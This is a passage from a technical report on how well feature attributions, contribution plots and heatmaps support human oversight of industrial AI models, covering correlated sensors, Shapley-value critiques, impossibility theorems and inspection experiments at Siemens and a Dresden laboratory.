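Engineers in statistical process monitoring have applied the same idea in contribution plots since the 1990s. Their usual model, principal component analysis, learns from normal data how the sensor readings vary together. It splits each new set of readings into a part that follows the usual pattern and a remainder for each sensor. The sum of the squared remainders, called the squared prediction error, serves as an alarm statistic, and the plot shows how much each sensor contributes to it. The arithmetic is the same for the autoencoder, which learns curved patterns instead of straight-line ones.

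Suppose the pump's vibration and temperature normally rise and fall together with the load, so that the two readings are about equal when measured in units of their usual spread. If vibration is at 3 and temperature at 1, the closest point that fits the pattern has both at 2. Each sensor then has a remainder of 1, and the plot shows two equal bars even if only the vibration is abnormal. If both readings are at 3, the remainders are zero and this statistic raises no alarm, although the failure model returns 0.80. Process monitoring therefore uses a second statistic, Hotelling's T², to detect readings that follow the usual pattern but lie unusually far from the average.

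A large bar in such a plot means that a sensor's reading differs from what the model predicted from the other readings, whereas a large SHAP bar on a failure model means that the sensor's reading raised the predicted risk. The two charts may look alike, but a sensor can have a large bar on one and none on the other.

### Time series and weights built into the model

Many industrial models take in a series of readings from each sensor rather than a single one, so each feature is one sensor's reading at one moment. Fifty sensors recorded every second for ten minutes produce 30,000 features. Each has almost no effect by itself, because the readings a second earlier and later carry nearly the same information. Replacing a single reading with its baseline value also creates a spike in the signal that no real machine would produce.

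Developers usually group the readings. They may treat a sensor's readings over a minute, or over the whole recording, as one feature and replace them all at once. Alternatively, they compute scores for single readings and add them up by sensor, by moment or both. The result is shown as a grid of sensors and times, a curve coloured by its scores, or one bar per sensor. The choice of groups affects the scores, since the score for a minute treated as one feature may not equal the sum of the scores for its seconds. Adding up scores can also hide effects that cancel out. If the pump's vibration raised the model's score by 0.30 in the first five minutes and lowered it by 0.30 in the next five, its total is zero, and vibration appears not to matter in the chart.

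The Shapley formula can be applied to several signals at once, because any group of readings from any number of sensors can be treated as one player. The practical obstacles are the number of features and the choice of a believable replacement for a missing stretch of signal. Dix and colleagues describe SHAP and a version of LIME for time series as limited to a single signal, which may be true of particular software.

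Some time-series models use attention, which means they calculate a weight for each moment or sensor while processing a case and use these weights to combine the inputs. The weights are positive and usually sum to 1. Displays often show them as importance scores, but they are intermediate results of the model's own calculation rather than post-hoc explanations, so they contain no error from a separate explanation procedure.

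Attention weights are easy to over-interpret. A weight of 0.70 on vibration means that vibration made up 70% of the mixture at one stage of the network. Later stages may amplify that signal, cancel it or reverse its effect. The weight has no sign, so the operator cannot tell from it whether vibration raised or lowered the pump's score. It also does not mean that vibration accounts for 70% of the rise from 0.10 to 0.80. To measure vibration's effect on the score, somebody still has to change the vibration readings and run the model again.

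## Mathematical results and computer tests of explanation accuracy

Researchers can test an explanation method without showing its output to technicians, either by proving what its numbers imply about a model or by planting a flaw in a model and checking whether the method exposes it. Both approaches have revealed serious limits, many of which come from correlated sensors. These are common in plants, where the pressure, flow, temperature and motor current in one line mostly rise and fall together. Two small calculations show the difficulty, one for a predictive model and one for an anomaly detector.

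### Two sensors that always agree

Suppose two temperature sensors in the same pipe always show the same value, which is 0 (normal) half the time and 1 (high) the other half. A model outputs the reading of sensor 1 and ignores sensor 2. Today both sensors read 1, so the output is 1, which is 0.5 above its average.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this case to compare the two versions introduced in the previous section. Conditional values fill in unknown readings only from past records that match the known ones, while interventional (or marginal) values fill them in from all past records. The expected outputs are:

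| Known readings | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sensor 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensor 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where sensor 2 alone is known. Sensor 1 read 1 in every past record where sensor 2 read 1, so the conditional expectation is 1. Averaging over the two possible orders gives conditional Shapley values of 0.25 for each sensor, and interventional values of 0.5 for sensor 1 and 0 for sensor 2.

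Janzing and colleagues consider the conditional answer wrong, because changing sensor 2 can never change the output. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that each answer suits a different purpose. They first trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set the top features to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell far more with the interventional ranking. They then took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional ranking found more of the 40, because the model had picked single genes out of correlated groups and the conditional values spread the credit to the other genes in each group.

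Both tests support the earlier advice to use interventional values to find out which inputs a model uses, and conditional values to find out which readings are informative, even if the model ignores them. Conditional values can also reveal that an input is standing in for another variable. In the earlier bearing example, the model relied on outdoor temperature because nobody had recorded the load. If the plant had recorded the load without giving it to the model, a conditional chart that included it could have shown the connection. Chen and colleagues found this effect in a model that predicted five-year mortality without body mass index. Body mass index still had a share of the conditional attribution because it correlates with inputs such as waist circumference.

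Specialists still disagree about which version to use by default. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), some researchers in risk management prefer conditional values, because interventional values rely on the model's outputs for combinations of readings that never occur and can be implausibly large for highly correlated features.

### When one of two matching sensors fails

The second calculation concerns contribution plots, which operators and experts commonly use to find the root cause of an alarm, as Wuyts, Gins and colleagues note in *Fault Identification in Batch Processes Using Process Data or Contribution Plots*. In this example, two sensors normally give equal readings, measured as deviations from their averages. When sensor 1 fails, the readings become (2, 0). As with the pump's readings in the previous section, a principal component model with one component reconstructs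 a pair of equal values, here (1, 1). Each reading differs from its reconstruction by 1, so the plot shows equal bars for the two sensors. However large the fault is, the plot attributes half of the error to the healthy sensor, an effect process engineers call smearing.

With three sensors, the faulty one can even have the shortest bar. Suppose that in normal operation, twice the first reading plus twice the second plus the third always equals zero. If the third sensor alone jumps by 9, the remainders are 2, 2 and 1, and the squared contributions are 4, 4 and 1. Alcala and Qin proved in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring* that this can happen with a single faulty sensor and a fault of any size.

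Each bar in their corrected plot shows how far the alarm statistic would fall if that sensor's reading were replaced by the best-fitting value. They proved that when one sensor has a large fault, no healthy sensor can get a longer bar in this plot than the faulty one. They also simulated 2,000 faults in a process with six sensors. Among the faults that the squared prediction error detected, the corrected plot identified the right sensor in 90.9% of cases and the ordinary plot in 78.3%. The gap was much smaller, 97.9% against 95.3%, when both plots explained an index that combines the squared prediction error with Hotelling's T².

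The proof allows ties, however, and at (2, 0) the corrected bars are still equal. The model alone cannot break the tie, because lowering sensor 1 to 0 restores the normal pattern just as well as raising sensor 2 to 2. Another formula, which multiplies each remainder by the sensor's deviation from its average, gives 2 and 0. It points to sensor 1 only because it gives more weight to sensors far from their average. If the machine was running at high load and both sensors should have read 2, then sensor 2 failed and the formula is wrong. An operator who knows the load can tell immediately which sensor failed.

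Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues showed in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control* that all three formulas smear, and that smearing tends to be worse between sensors that correlate in normal operation. In their simulations, the two better formulas beat a plain list of each sensor's deviation from its average only for small faults in a single sensor. When two sensors failed at once, the plain list was right much more often, and the ordinary contributions to the squared prediction error identified both sensors in at most 7% of cases. They advise using contribution plots only if the components have a sound physical interpretation. In a simulation with 15 process variables, *Structured Sparsity Modeling for Improved Multivariate Statistical Analysis based Fault Isolation* (2020) found high corrected contributions for the faulty variable 7 but also for variables 1, 2, 6 and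 10.

Shapley values help somewhat in locating the anomalous feature. Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, altered one value at a time in a table of car specifications. In one trial the altered value was the car's weight, but engine size had the largest reconstruction error. Over all the trials, conditional Shapley values of the total error located the altered feature more often than the features' individual errors did. They would still attribute the error almost equally to both readings at (2, 0), because each reading looks normal on its own.

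Autoencoders can smear for the same reason, since a faulty reading fed into the network affects the reconstruction of the healthy ones. The ring charts designed for the Boxberg power plant add up reconstruction errors by sensor, so the sensor with the largest share is not necessarily the broken one. The display also plots the actual signals beside the chart, so the operator can check the chart against them.

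### Objections to Shapley values and proposed corrections

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that both conditional and interventional Shapley values have serious defects. Conditional values depend on how many copies of a reading count as separate features, and plants often install duplicate sensors. In the pump example from the previous section, if the conditional expectations match the four scores in the first table, vibration gets 0.40 and temperature 0.30 as before. If the plant adds a second vibration probe that always matches the first, the two probes get 0.17 each and temperature gets 0.37. Temperature now outranks vibration, even if the technician adds the two probes' Shapley values together, although the model's outputs have not changed for any real record.

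Interventional values have a different defect, because they rest on combinations of readings that cannot occur. A soft sensor might receive the flow through a heat exchanger, the temperature difference across it and the heat transferred, which is proportional to the product of the other two. The calculation changes the heat but not the flow or the temperature difference. The training data contained no such records, so the model's outputs for them are largely arbitrary, yet they still enter the explanation. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) similarly criticizes methods that treat sensors and moments as independent, calling them unreliable for finding root causes in complex systems. Explanations can also be manipulated so that an objectionable model looks acceptable.

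A further objection applies even when all sensors are independent. If a model multiplies three readings that each average zero, the explanation credits each reading with exactly a third of the output, regardless of the reading's size. For example, readings of 1, 2 and 10 produce an output of 20, and each is credited with about 6.67.

Chen and colleagues reply that having two versions is not a flaw, since each has its use. Their argument is convincing on that point, but it doesn't resolve the problems with duplicate sensors or the three equal bars.

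Some researchers propose adding causal knowledge to Shapley values. One version averages only over feature orders in which causes come before their effects, so a duplicate that follows another reading gets a value of zero. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) also separates a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its effect through other features. Kumar and colleagues object that the results depend heavily on how much the user knows about causes, and Chen and colleagues, in their later review of algorithms, consider causal versions less practical. The objection may matter less in a plant, where process engineers know that the pump drives the flow and have diagrams showing this. Control loops would still be a problem because the temperature and the valve affect each other.

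Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva object to Shapley values on logical grounds. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of readings that is enough to guarantee the output. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that irrelevant features can have nonzero Shapley values, that relevant ones can have a value of zero, and that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings occur for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. These problems affect exact Shapley values, so more computing time doesn't remove them.

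In an invented example, an alarm sounds if the temperature is high or the coolant pump is off. Today the temperature is high and the pump is on. High temperature guarantees the alarm, so the state of the pump is irrelevant in Huang and Marques-Silva's sense. If all four combinations are equally likely, the Shapley values are 0.375 for temperature and −0.125 for the pump. One can defend the negative value as correct, because a running pump makes an alarm less likely when the temperature is unknown. But an operator who asks why the alarm is sounding now already knows the temperature, so the pump's value distracts from the answer.

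*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the problem to the formula's averaging over every group of features, including groups that should not count. It concludes that the approach is fundamentally flawed. That conclusion is too strong, because the loan test found a task on which the values do well. Still, the definition of relevance is close to what an operator wants from an alarm. The 2023 paper on inadequacy proposes a score that is consistent with this definition, and software should be able to compute it efficiently for some models, such as decision trees. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, mention a refinement by Letoffe and colleagues.

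### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Technicians are likely to ask how a model's output would change if a reading were a little higher or lower. The most general negative result, proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), is that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot guarantee a better answer to this question than guessing.

The theorem applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness, also called local accuracy, means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the average baseline output. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

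There are also two assumptions about the situation:

- The feature can vary continuously around today's value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of interest.
- The type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near today's value with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

Suppose a technician uses only the attributions to decide whether the score rises or falls with temperature. Call the guaranteed probability of a correct answer *sensitivity* if the score rises and *specificity* if it falls. The theorem states that

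$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

The two therefore add up to 1 at most, and a coin toss already achieves that, with 0.5 for each.

Suppose two models each use one sensor, and both give a score of 0.10 at the baseline reading and 0.80 at today's reading. In the first, the score rises steadily with the reading and would keep rising above today's value. In the second, it peaks at 0.95 just below today's reading and then falls. Completeness forces the attribution to be 0.70 in both, so no rule for reading the bar can distinguish the models. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for any two local behaviours and any value of the attribution. One therefore can't infer from a positive bar that a higher reading would raise the score, or from a bar of zero that the model ignores the sensor.

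This result is about guarantees across every model that a neural network could represent, including contrived ones that no training run would produce, so it can't show that the chart for a particular compressor is misleading. Two further results in the paper address this objection. For a simple family of curves with randomly drawn coefficients, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the true slope in 25% to 50% of cases. The team also ran tests on eight standard datasets, five of them tables (such as wine chemistry and credit applications) and three of them image collections. They trained ten networks on each dataset, explained 20 examples and varied single features by up to 10% of their range to check the explanations against the model's actual behavior. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all tests, both on the direction of a feature's effect and on whether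 the model was sensitive to the feature at all. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

Attributions can still be informative in other ways. In the wind turbine study described earlier, agreement between a model's attributions and a physical formula predicted the model's error over a full year. The theorem doesn't contradict this result, because the study didn't use individual attributions to predict the effect of changing an input.

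The remedy for the local question is to run the model again. If a technician wants to know whether the alarm would clear at 70 degrees, software can enter 70 degrees and show the result. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how many runs are enough to discover that a model reacts to a feature. If the output can change by at most *L* times the change in the input, then *n* runs at random values within a range *δ* detect an effect of size *ε* with probability

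$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never report an effect that isn't there. With *L* = 1, a range of 5% and an effect of 1%, five runs detect the effect with 92% probability. The number grows exponentially when several features change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the paper estimates roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. Direct queries are therefore cheap for an expert who suspects a particular sensor, and expensive for one who has no idea where to look.

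### Randomised models and deleted readings

A heatmap that shows what a model has learned should change if the learning is erased. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing the trained weights in image networks with random ones, layer by layer, and comparing the heatmaps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as they should. Those from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that produces especially sharp pictures, hardly changed when the higher layers were random. They mostly traced the edges in the photograph. An inspector could therefore take a crisp outline around a crack as evidence that the network had found the crack, even if the network had learned nothing.

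Passing this check is only a minimum requirement, since a heatmap can depend on the model and still mark the wrong places. Later tests therefore delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the model's output changes. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to NASA's simulated records of aircraft engines running to failure, a standard benchmark for estimating remaining useful life (RUL). The networks being explained receive the last 30 flight cycles of sensor readings and predict how many cycles the engine has left, up to a cap of 125.

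The team compared integrated gradients, attention weights and occlusion, which blanks out a short stretch of one sensor's signal and records the change in the prediction. The main test, on 40 engines, included these three checks:

| | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in prediction after deleting the top 20% of readings (cycles) | 35.8 | 35.3 | 12.6 |
| Rank agreement after adding 5% noise to the readings | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
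| Rank agreement after retraining the network | 0.63 | 0.56 | not tested |

Deleting the readings that attention ranked highest changed the prediction only about a third as much. Attention also did worse in a reverse check, which starts from a blank signal and restores only the top-ranked readings. The comparison is a little unfair because the attention weights came from a different network and rank moments but not sensors. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that attention should not be used to single out a sensor, and that a heatmap should not be treated as a diagnosis if deleting the readings it ranks highest barely changes the prediction.

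The second row of the table shows why stability is a poor test of accuracy. All three methods were almost perfectly stable under noise, including the one that did badly on deletion. The third row matters more in practice, because plants retrain their models as machines wear. The explanations ranked the readings quite differently for two networks with the same design and data but different random starting values. This need not be an error in the explanations, because the two networks may use different sensors. But a technician who has learned what the usual chart looks like will see it change after an update, even when the engine has not changed.

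In their deletion test, Nguyen and colleagues replace a reading with its average, which creates signals that no engine would produce. Occlusion works in the same way, so the test may favour it. Because of these weaknesses, *GRAIL* (2026), a comparison of explanation methods for time series, scores every method twice, once with neutral replacement values and once with regenerated signals that resemble real ones. The truly important regions are marked in its synthetic and heart data, but not in its two industrial datasets.

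In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) tested explanations against known answers by training neural networks on synthetic tables with 20 features, of which only five or six determined the correct label. When the label depended on weighted sums of features, SHAP assigned 16% of its total attribution to the irrelevant features and LIME assigned 17%. When it depended on products of features, as in the pump example, these shares rose to 50% for SHAP and 63% for LIME. In that test, LIME's six top-ranked features included 37% of the six that mattered most, compared with 30% for random picks. Katakam's own method did better, assigning 40% of its attribution to irrelevant features.

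These figures probably overstate the errors, because the correct answers come from the rule that generated the data, not from the trained networks. The networks fitted their training data perfectly but reached only 84% to 92% accuracy on new data, so they may well have learned some of the noise. If so, an explanation that attributes a network's output to noise could be faithful to the network and still count as an error. The benchmark therefore can't separate a bad explanation from a bad model. It does measure whether attributions are true of the process behind the data, which matters to a technician looking for a fault. On two real datasets, Katakam removed the top-ranked features and retrained the model, and the five methods were almost indistinguishable on this test.

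### Disagreement between methods and hidden shortcuts

Developers often run several explanation methods on the same output and get different rankings. In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem. Data scientists they interviewed said they encountered it regularly and had no principled way to resolve it. Some disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. The pump's vibration had an attribution of 0.40 under SHAP and 0.47 under LIME, and both numbers were correct, but anyone comparing the two charts still has to know what each method measures.

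One response is to keep only what the methods agree on. *LiteInception* (2026), a system for diagnosing faults in light aircraft, ranks sensors with four attribution methods and counts a sensor as critical only if all four place it in their top five for a given type of fault. This filters out the quirks of individual methods, but agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Methods that use the same baseline miss the same things because of it, and as Katakam points out, scoring methods by their agreement rewards conformity. LiteInception also selects its critical sensors from 30 correctly diagnosed cases per fault, so the selection doesn't show how the explanations look when the diagnosis is wrong, which an overseer needs to know.

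The same gap matters for shortcuts, such as the chalk rings in the inspection photographs. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained image models to rely on artificial signals unrelated to the task, then checked whether explanations revealed this reliance. The methods were ineffective when the user did not know the signal in advance, especially for signals that do not show up as an object, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also sometimes pointed to an artificial signal in models that did not use it.

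This makes it less likely that an inspector will notice a problem just by looking at heatmaps. A red patch on a heatmap can mark chalk, but not the brightness of a new lamp. However, an inspector who suspects the lamp or the chalk doesn't need a heatmap to check. The inspector contributes the knowledge that someone once drew chalk rings on the parts, and a developer can edit the chalk out of a few photographs, or darken them, and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly in this way.

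### The case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions developers should stop explaining black boxes and build models that people can read. A post-hoc explanation cannot match the original model in every case, because it could then replace the model. It must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user does not know which. Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. She argues that the difference is often small when the data are structured, the features are meaningful and developers have prepared the data carefully.

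Adebayo has since moved in the same direction, co-authoring *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents a language model whose outputs pass through a layer of labelled concepts, so that each concept's contribution can be determined exactly. Its average benchmark results were within about 10% of those of comparable models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and the penalty for interpretability did not grow with model size. This weakens the old assumption that large networks must be opaque, but the results are for text rather than vibration data, and somebody would have to compile a suitable list of concepts for bearings or castings.

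Rudin's advice fits many soft sensors and failure models with a few dozen meaningful inputs, and a plant should try a readable model there first. It is harder to follow for photographs and raw vibration signals, where a single pixel or sample means nothing and neural networks may be much more accurate. Many plants also buy their models inside a supplier's equipment, or have already tested and approved them, and cannot replace them at will. The only explanations available for these systems are imperfect ones.

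Readability also doesn't prevent every mistake described here. Principal component analysis is among the simplest monitoring models, and anyone can check its arithmetic, yet its contribution plot still points to a healthy sensor at (2, 0). Users of a readable model can be sure what it computes and still be unsure what has happened to the machine.

### Consequences for the four oversight tasks

These results matter most for noticing a faulty model. Before release, engineers can choose interventional values, repeat the explanation after retraining, and test specific suspicions by changing an input and rerunning the model. These steps all require a developer's help, and the suspicions have to come from someone who knows the plant.

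For someone deciding whether to accept or reject a single output, the results mainly show how a chart can be misread. The technician can't tell from a long bar what would clear the alarm, and the sensor with the longest bar may be healthy. A good score in a deletion test doesn't mean that the output is right, since an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a wrong prediction. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether more accurate explanations lead to better decisions.

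The tests provide little evidence on whether explanations help experts recognise when conditions have moved outside the range covered by the model's training data. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their deletion test on engines with six operating conditions, but the networks had seen all six in training. A test for this task would have to give a model data from a new material or a worn pump and check whether its explanations change. Proofs and benchmarks don't apply to the last task, overruling, stopping or reporting a model, because an operator's ability to do this depends on her authority and the time she has.

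## Experiments with highlighted images in quality inspection

Two sets of experiments have tested whether highlighted images help people inspect industrial products. In a Siemens factory, heatmaps made staff considerably more accurate. In a university laboratory, highlights also reduced errors on average, but when a highlight marked the wrong place, people missed more than half of the faults. In both settings, most of the benefit came from people following correct outputs, and little came from them catching wrong outputs, which is what oversight requires.

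### Circuit boards at a Siemens factory

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised experiment in Zug, Switzerland, with 48 manufacturing employees, quality engineers and team leaders. Each participant approved or rejected photographs of 200 printed circuit boards, 28 of which had a missing, wrong or faulty component. They had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per board.

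Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board for reference and a quality score from 0 to 100. The score measured how closely the photograph under inspection resembled photographs of faultless boards. Participants read in the instructions that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could make mistakes. Twenty-six people, chosen at random, also saw an anomaly heatmap.

| | Score only (22 people) | Score and heatmap (26 people) | Model alone |
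|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards rejected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of faultless boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. The heatmaps raised it by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 3.3 to 12.0). Both groups took about five seconds per board, so the heatmaps did not slow people down.

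The last row of the table is weaker evidence for oversight than it looks, because it rests on only five boards. The model rejected 26 of the 28 defective boards (92.9%). Its balanced accuracy of 95.6% implies that it passed about 98.3% of the faultless ones, or 169 of 172. It therefore made five errors, two missed defects and three false alarms, and the counts in the supplement by Senoner and colleagues confirm this. The 22 people without heatmaps each judged these five boards and got about 95 of 110 decisions right. The 26 people with heatmaps got about 126 of 130 right. In the whole experiment, people followed a wrong output about 15 times without heatmaps and about 4 times with them. Because all 240 decisions concerned the same five boards, other boards might have given a different result.

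People can also overrule a wrong output without noticing that it is wrong. Someone who approved every board without looking would have overruled all three false alarms, which were 60% of the model's errors.

The rest of the gain came from the 195 boards on which the model was right. Without heatmaps, people wrongly overruled the model on about 13 of these boards each, compared with about 3 with heatmaps. Per person, the heatmaps therefore prevented about ten of these errors and about half an error from following a wrong output.

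The missed defects fit this pattern. People without heatmaps approved an average of five defective boards each. They rarely followed the model's mistakes, so the model must have correctly flagged at least four of the five. They presumably saw the low score, searched for the defect without a heatmap to show them where to look, and concluded that the score was wrong when they did not find it.

The factory would have done almost as well by following the model alone as by having people check it with heatmaps. People with heatmaps missed about two defects each, as many as the model did. They did better only on the faultless boards, where they wrongly rejected fewer than one each, while the model rejected three. People who saw only the score did clearly worse than the model alone. Green, following Bainbridge, objects to having people check a system that outperforms them in this way.

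### Untrained participants and radiologists

Senoner and colleagues expected heatmaps to help because experts can compare them with their knowledge of the product. If that were the main reason, people without such knowledge should benefit much less. The team repeated the task online with crowdworkers who had no background in circuit boards and had completed only a short tutorial. Among the 288 people who had the model's help, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, to 87.6%. Participants overruled 79.1% of the model's wrong outputs with heatmaps, compared with 65.8% without them. Another 142 people worked without the model and reached a balanced accuracy of 72.4%.

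The gain was nearly as large as in the factory. The factory staff were more accurate, so expertise mattered for the task, but it added little to the benefit of the heatmap. This is probably because anyone can compare the marked spot with the reference picture and see that a component is missing.

Senoner and colleagues also tested 113 radiologists, who had no such reference. They looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. All of them saw a score from a neural network, and 52 also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap. The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but the radiologists who had them overruled fewer of the network's errors:

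| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

This network also made five errors, so the second row corresponds to 176 of 305 decisions without heatmaps and 132 of 260 with them. With heatmaps, the radiologists followed the network more often, whether it was right or wrong. This improved their accuracy overall because the network was right on 45 of the 50 images, but if anything it weakened oversight. The paper reports no significance test for the drop in overruling, so the drop may be due to chance.

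The two results probably differ because a circuit board is easier to check than a lung. An inspector can tell almost immediately whether a marked spot on a board is a defect, whereas a marked region of a lung still requires a difficult judgement, which the colour may influence. Industrial inspection tasks range between these two cases, with missing screws closer to the circuit boards and X-ray images of castings or welds perhaps closer to the lungs.

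### Misplaced highlights on chocolate moulds

In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) deliberately created cases in which the model was right but the heatmap marked the wrong place, a situation the Siemens experiment did not examine. They ran two laboratory experiments at the Dresden University of Technology, each with 30 people from the university's volunteer pool. Participants saw a photograph of a mould with 81 chocolate bars and had five seconds to decide whether any bar was faulty.

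Before each photograph, a screen showed a message that "machine learning" had classified the chocolate as faulty or okay. In half of the trials with this support, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty". The researchers chose the verdicts and placed the boxes themselves, without using a model, so that they could control how often each was wrong.

In the second experiment, all faults were small fractures, the hardest type to see in the first. Each participant judged 150 photographs with boxes and 150 matching ones without:

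| Situation | Photographs | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present, verdict "faulty", box on the fault | 70 | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Fault present, verdict "faulty", box on an intact bar | 15 | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Fault present, verdict "okay", no box | 15 | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| No fault, verdict "faulty", box on an intact bar | 15 | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| No fault, verdict "okay", no box | 35 | 2.8% | 2.2% |

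Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. Correct boxes almost eliminated errors, and misplaced boxes nearly doubled them. The first experiment, which included easier faults such as air bubbles and nuts, showed the same pattern with smaller effects. There, correct boxes reduced the error rate from 19.3% to 5.0%, and misplaced ones raised it from 17.2% to 27.4%.

Across all photographs in the second experiment, the boxes cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%. The average effect in the chocolate experiments is therefore consistent with that in the Siemens experiment. The results seem to conflict only because Müller and colleagues deliberately misplaced some highlights and counted those cases separately. Senoner and colleagues do not report how often their heatmaps marked the wrong part of a board, but this was probably rare because the score and the heatmap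 both measured differences from a faultless board.

The important rows for oversight are the missed faults and the false alarms, because in both the verdict was wrong. The boxes did not significantly reduce errors in either.

### Why people missed the faults

Müller and colleagues recorded where participants looked. In the second experiment, people who saw a misplaced box searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds without boxes. They looked at the fault in 53.6% of these photographs, down from 74.9% without boxes. This 21-point drop is close to the 25-point rise in errors, so most of the extra errors probably occurred because people never looked at the faulty bar. They decided no faster overall, because they spent the saved time looking at the box.

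The verdict "faulty" was correct in these photographs, so blind trust would have produced no errors. Participants instead checked the highlighted box, saw intact chocolate, concluded that the verdict was wrong and overruled it. A bad explanation had made them reject a correct output, which is underreliance.

When an explanation conflicts with what a person sees, the explanation may be at fault rather than the model. That was the case here, but participants blamed the model. On the screen, a misplaced box looks the same as a false alarm, since both show a box around an intact bar. For false alarms, ending the search early worked well. It cut the time spent searching the rest of the mould from 3.9 to 2.1 seconds without adding errors. But the experiment contained as many misplaced boxes as false alarms, so a box on an intact bar meant a 50% chance of a fault somewhere else. Participants could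 only rule out a fault by searching the whole mould, and the boxes led them to cut that search short.

Participants varied widely in how long they kept searching, and very few stopped almost completely. Müller and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may have been a way to save effort, because there were 80 other bars to check. They also mention a related study in which the system highlighted only some faults, and a small group of participants stopped looking for others once they had seen one highlighted.

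### How many misplaced highlights cancel the benefit

The error rates from the second chocolate experiment allow a rough break-even calculation for faulty products that the model has correctly flagged. A correct highlight lowers the error rate by 32.7 − 1.9 = 30.8 points. A misplaced one raises it by 54.1 − 29.3 = 24.8 points. If *m* is the share of highlights that are misplaced, gains and losses cancel when

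$$30.8\,(1-m) = 24.8\,m, \qquad m = \frac{30.8}{30.8+24.8} \approx 0.55.$$

Highlights would thus reduce missed faults as long as fewer than about 55% of them were misplaced. The threshold from the first experiment is similar, at 58%. Only 15 of the 85 highlights (18%) were misplaced.

The 55% should not serve as a quality target, because the calculation assumes that people react to each box in the same way no matter how often boxes are wrong. An inspector who finds that every second box is misplaced would probably learn to disregard empty boxes and go back to searching the whole mould. Both the gain from correct boxes and the loss from misplaced ones would then shrink. If only one box in a hundred were misplaced, inspectors might stop searching elsewhere, and the loss from each misplaced box could exceed 24.8 points.

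The calculation also treats all faults alike. If a method marks scratches correctly but regularly misplaces the highlight for hairline cracks, inspectors would miss fewer faults overall but more of the cracks, which may be the faults that matter most.

Real highlights can be misplaced much more often than in the laboratory. In *Deciding Without Pointing*, Lee (2026) tested Clef-flash, a model that answers yes-or-no questions about photographs, on a standard collection of images of 15 types of product. The model was good at separating defective from faultless items without having seen any pictures of them in the test set-up. Lee then extracted the attention weights from the part of the model that produces the answer and displayed them as a map. The map ranked a randomly chosen defective pixel above a randomly chosen sound one in only 39% of comparisons. Guessing would give 50%, and a blob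 in the middle of every picture gave 76%. The map's highest-ranked cell lay on the defect in 7.2% of the images, so a display that marked only that cell would be misplaced about 93% of the time.

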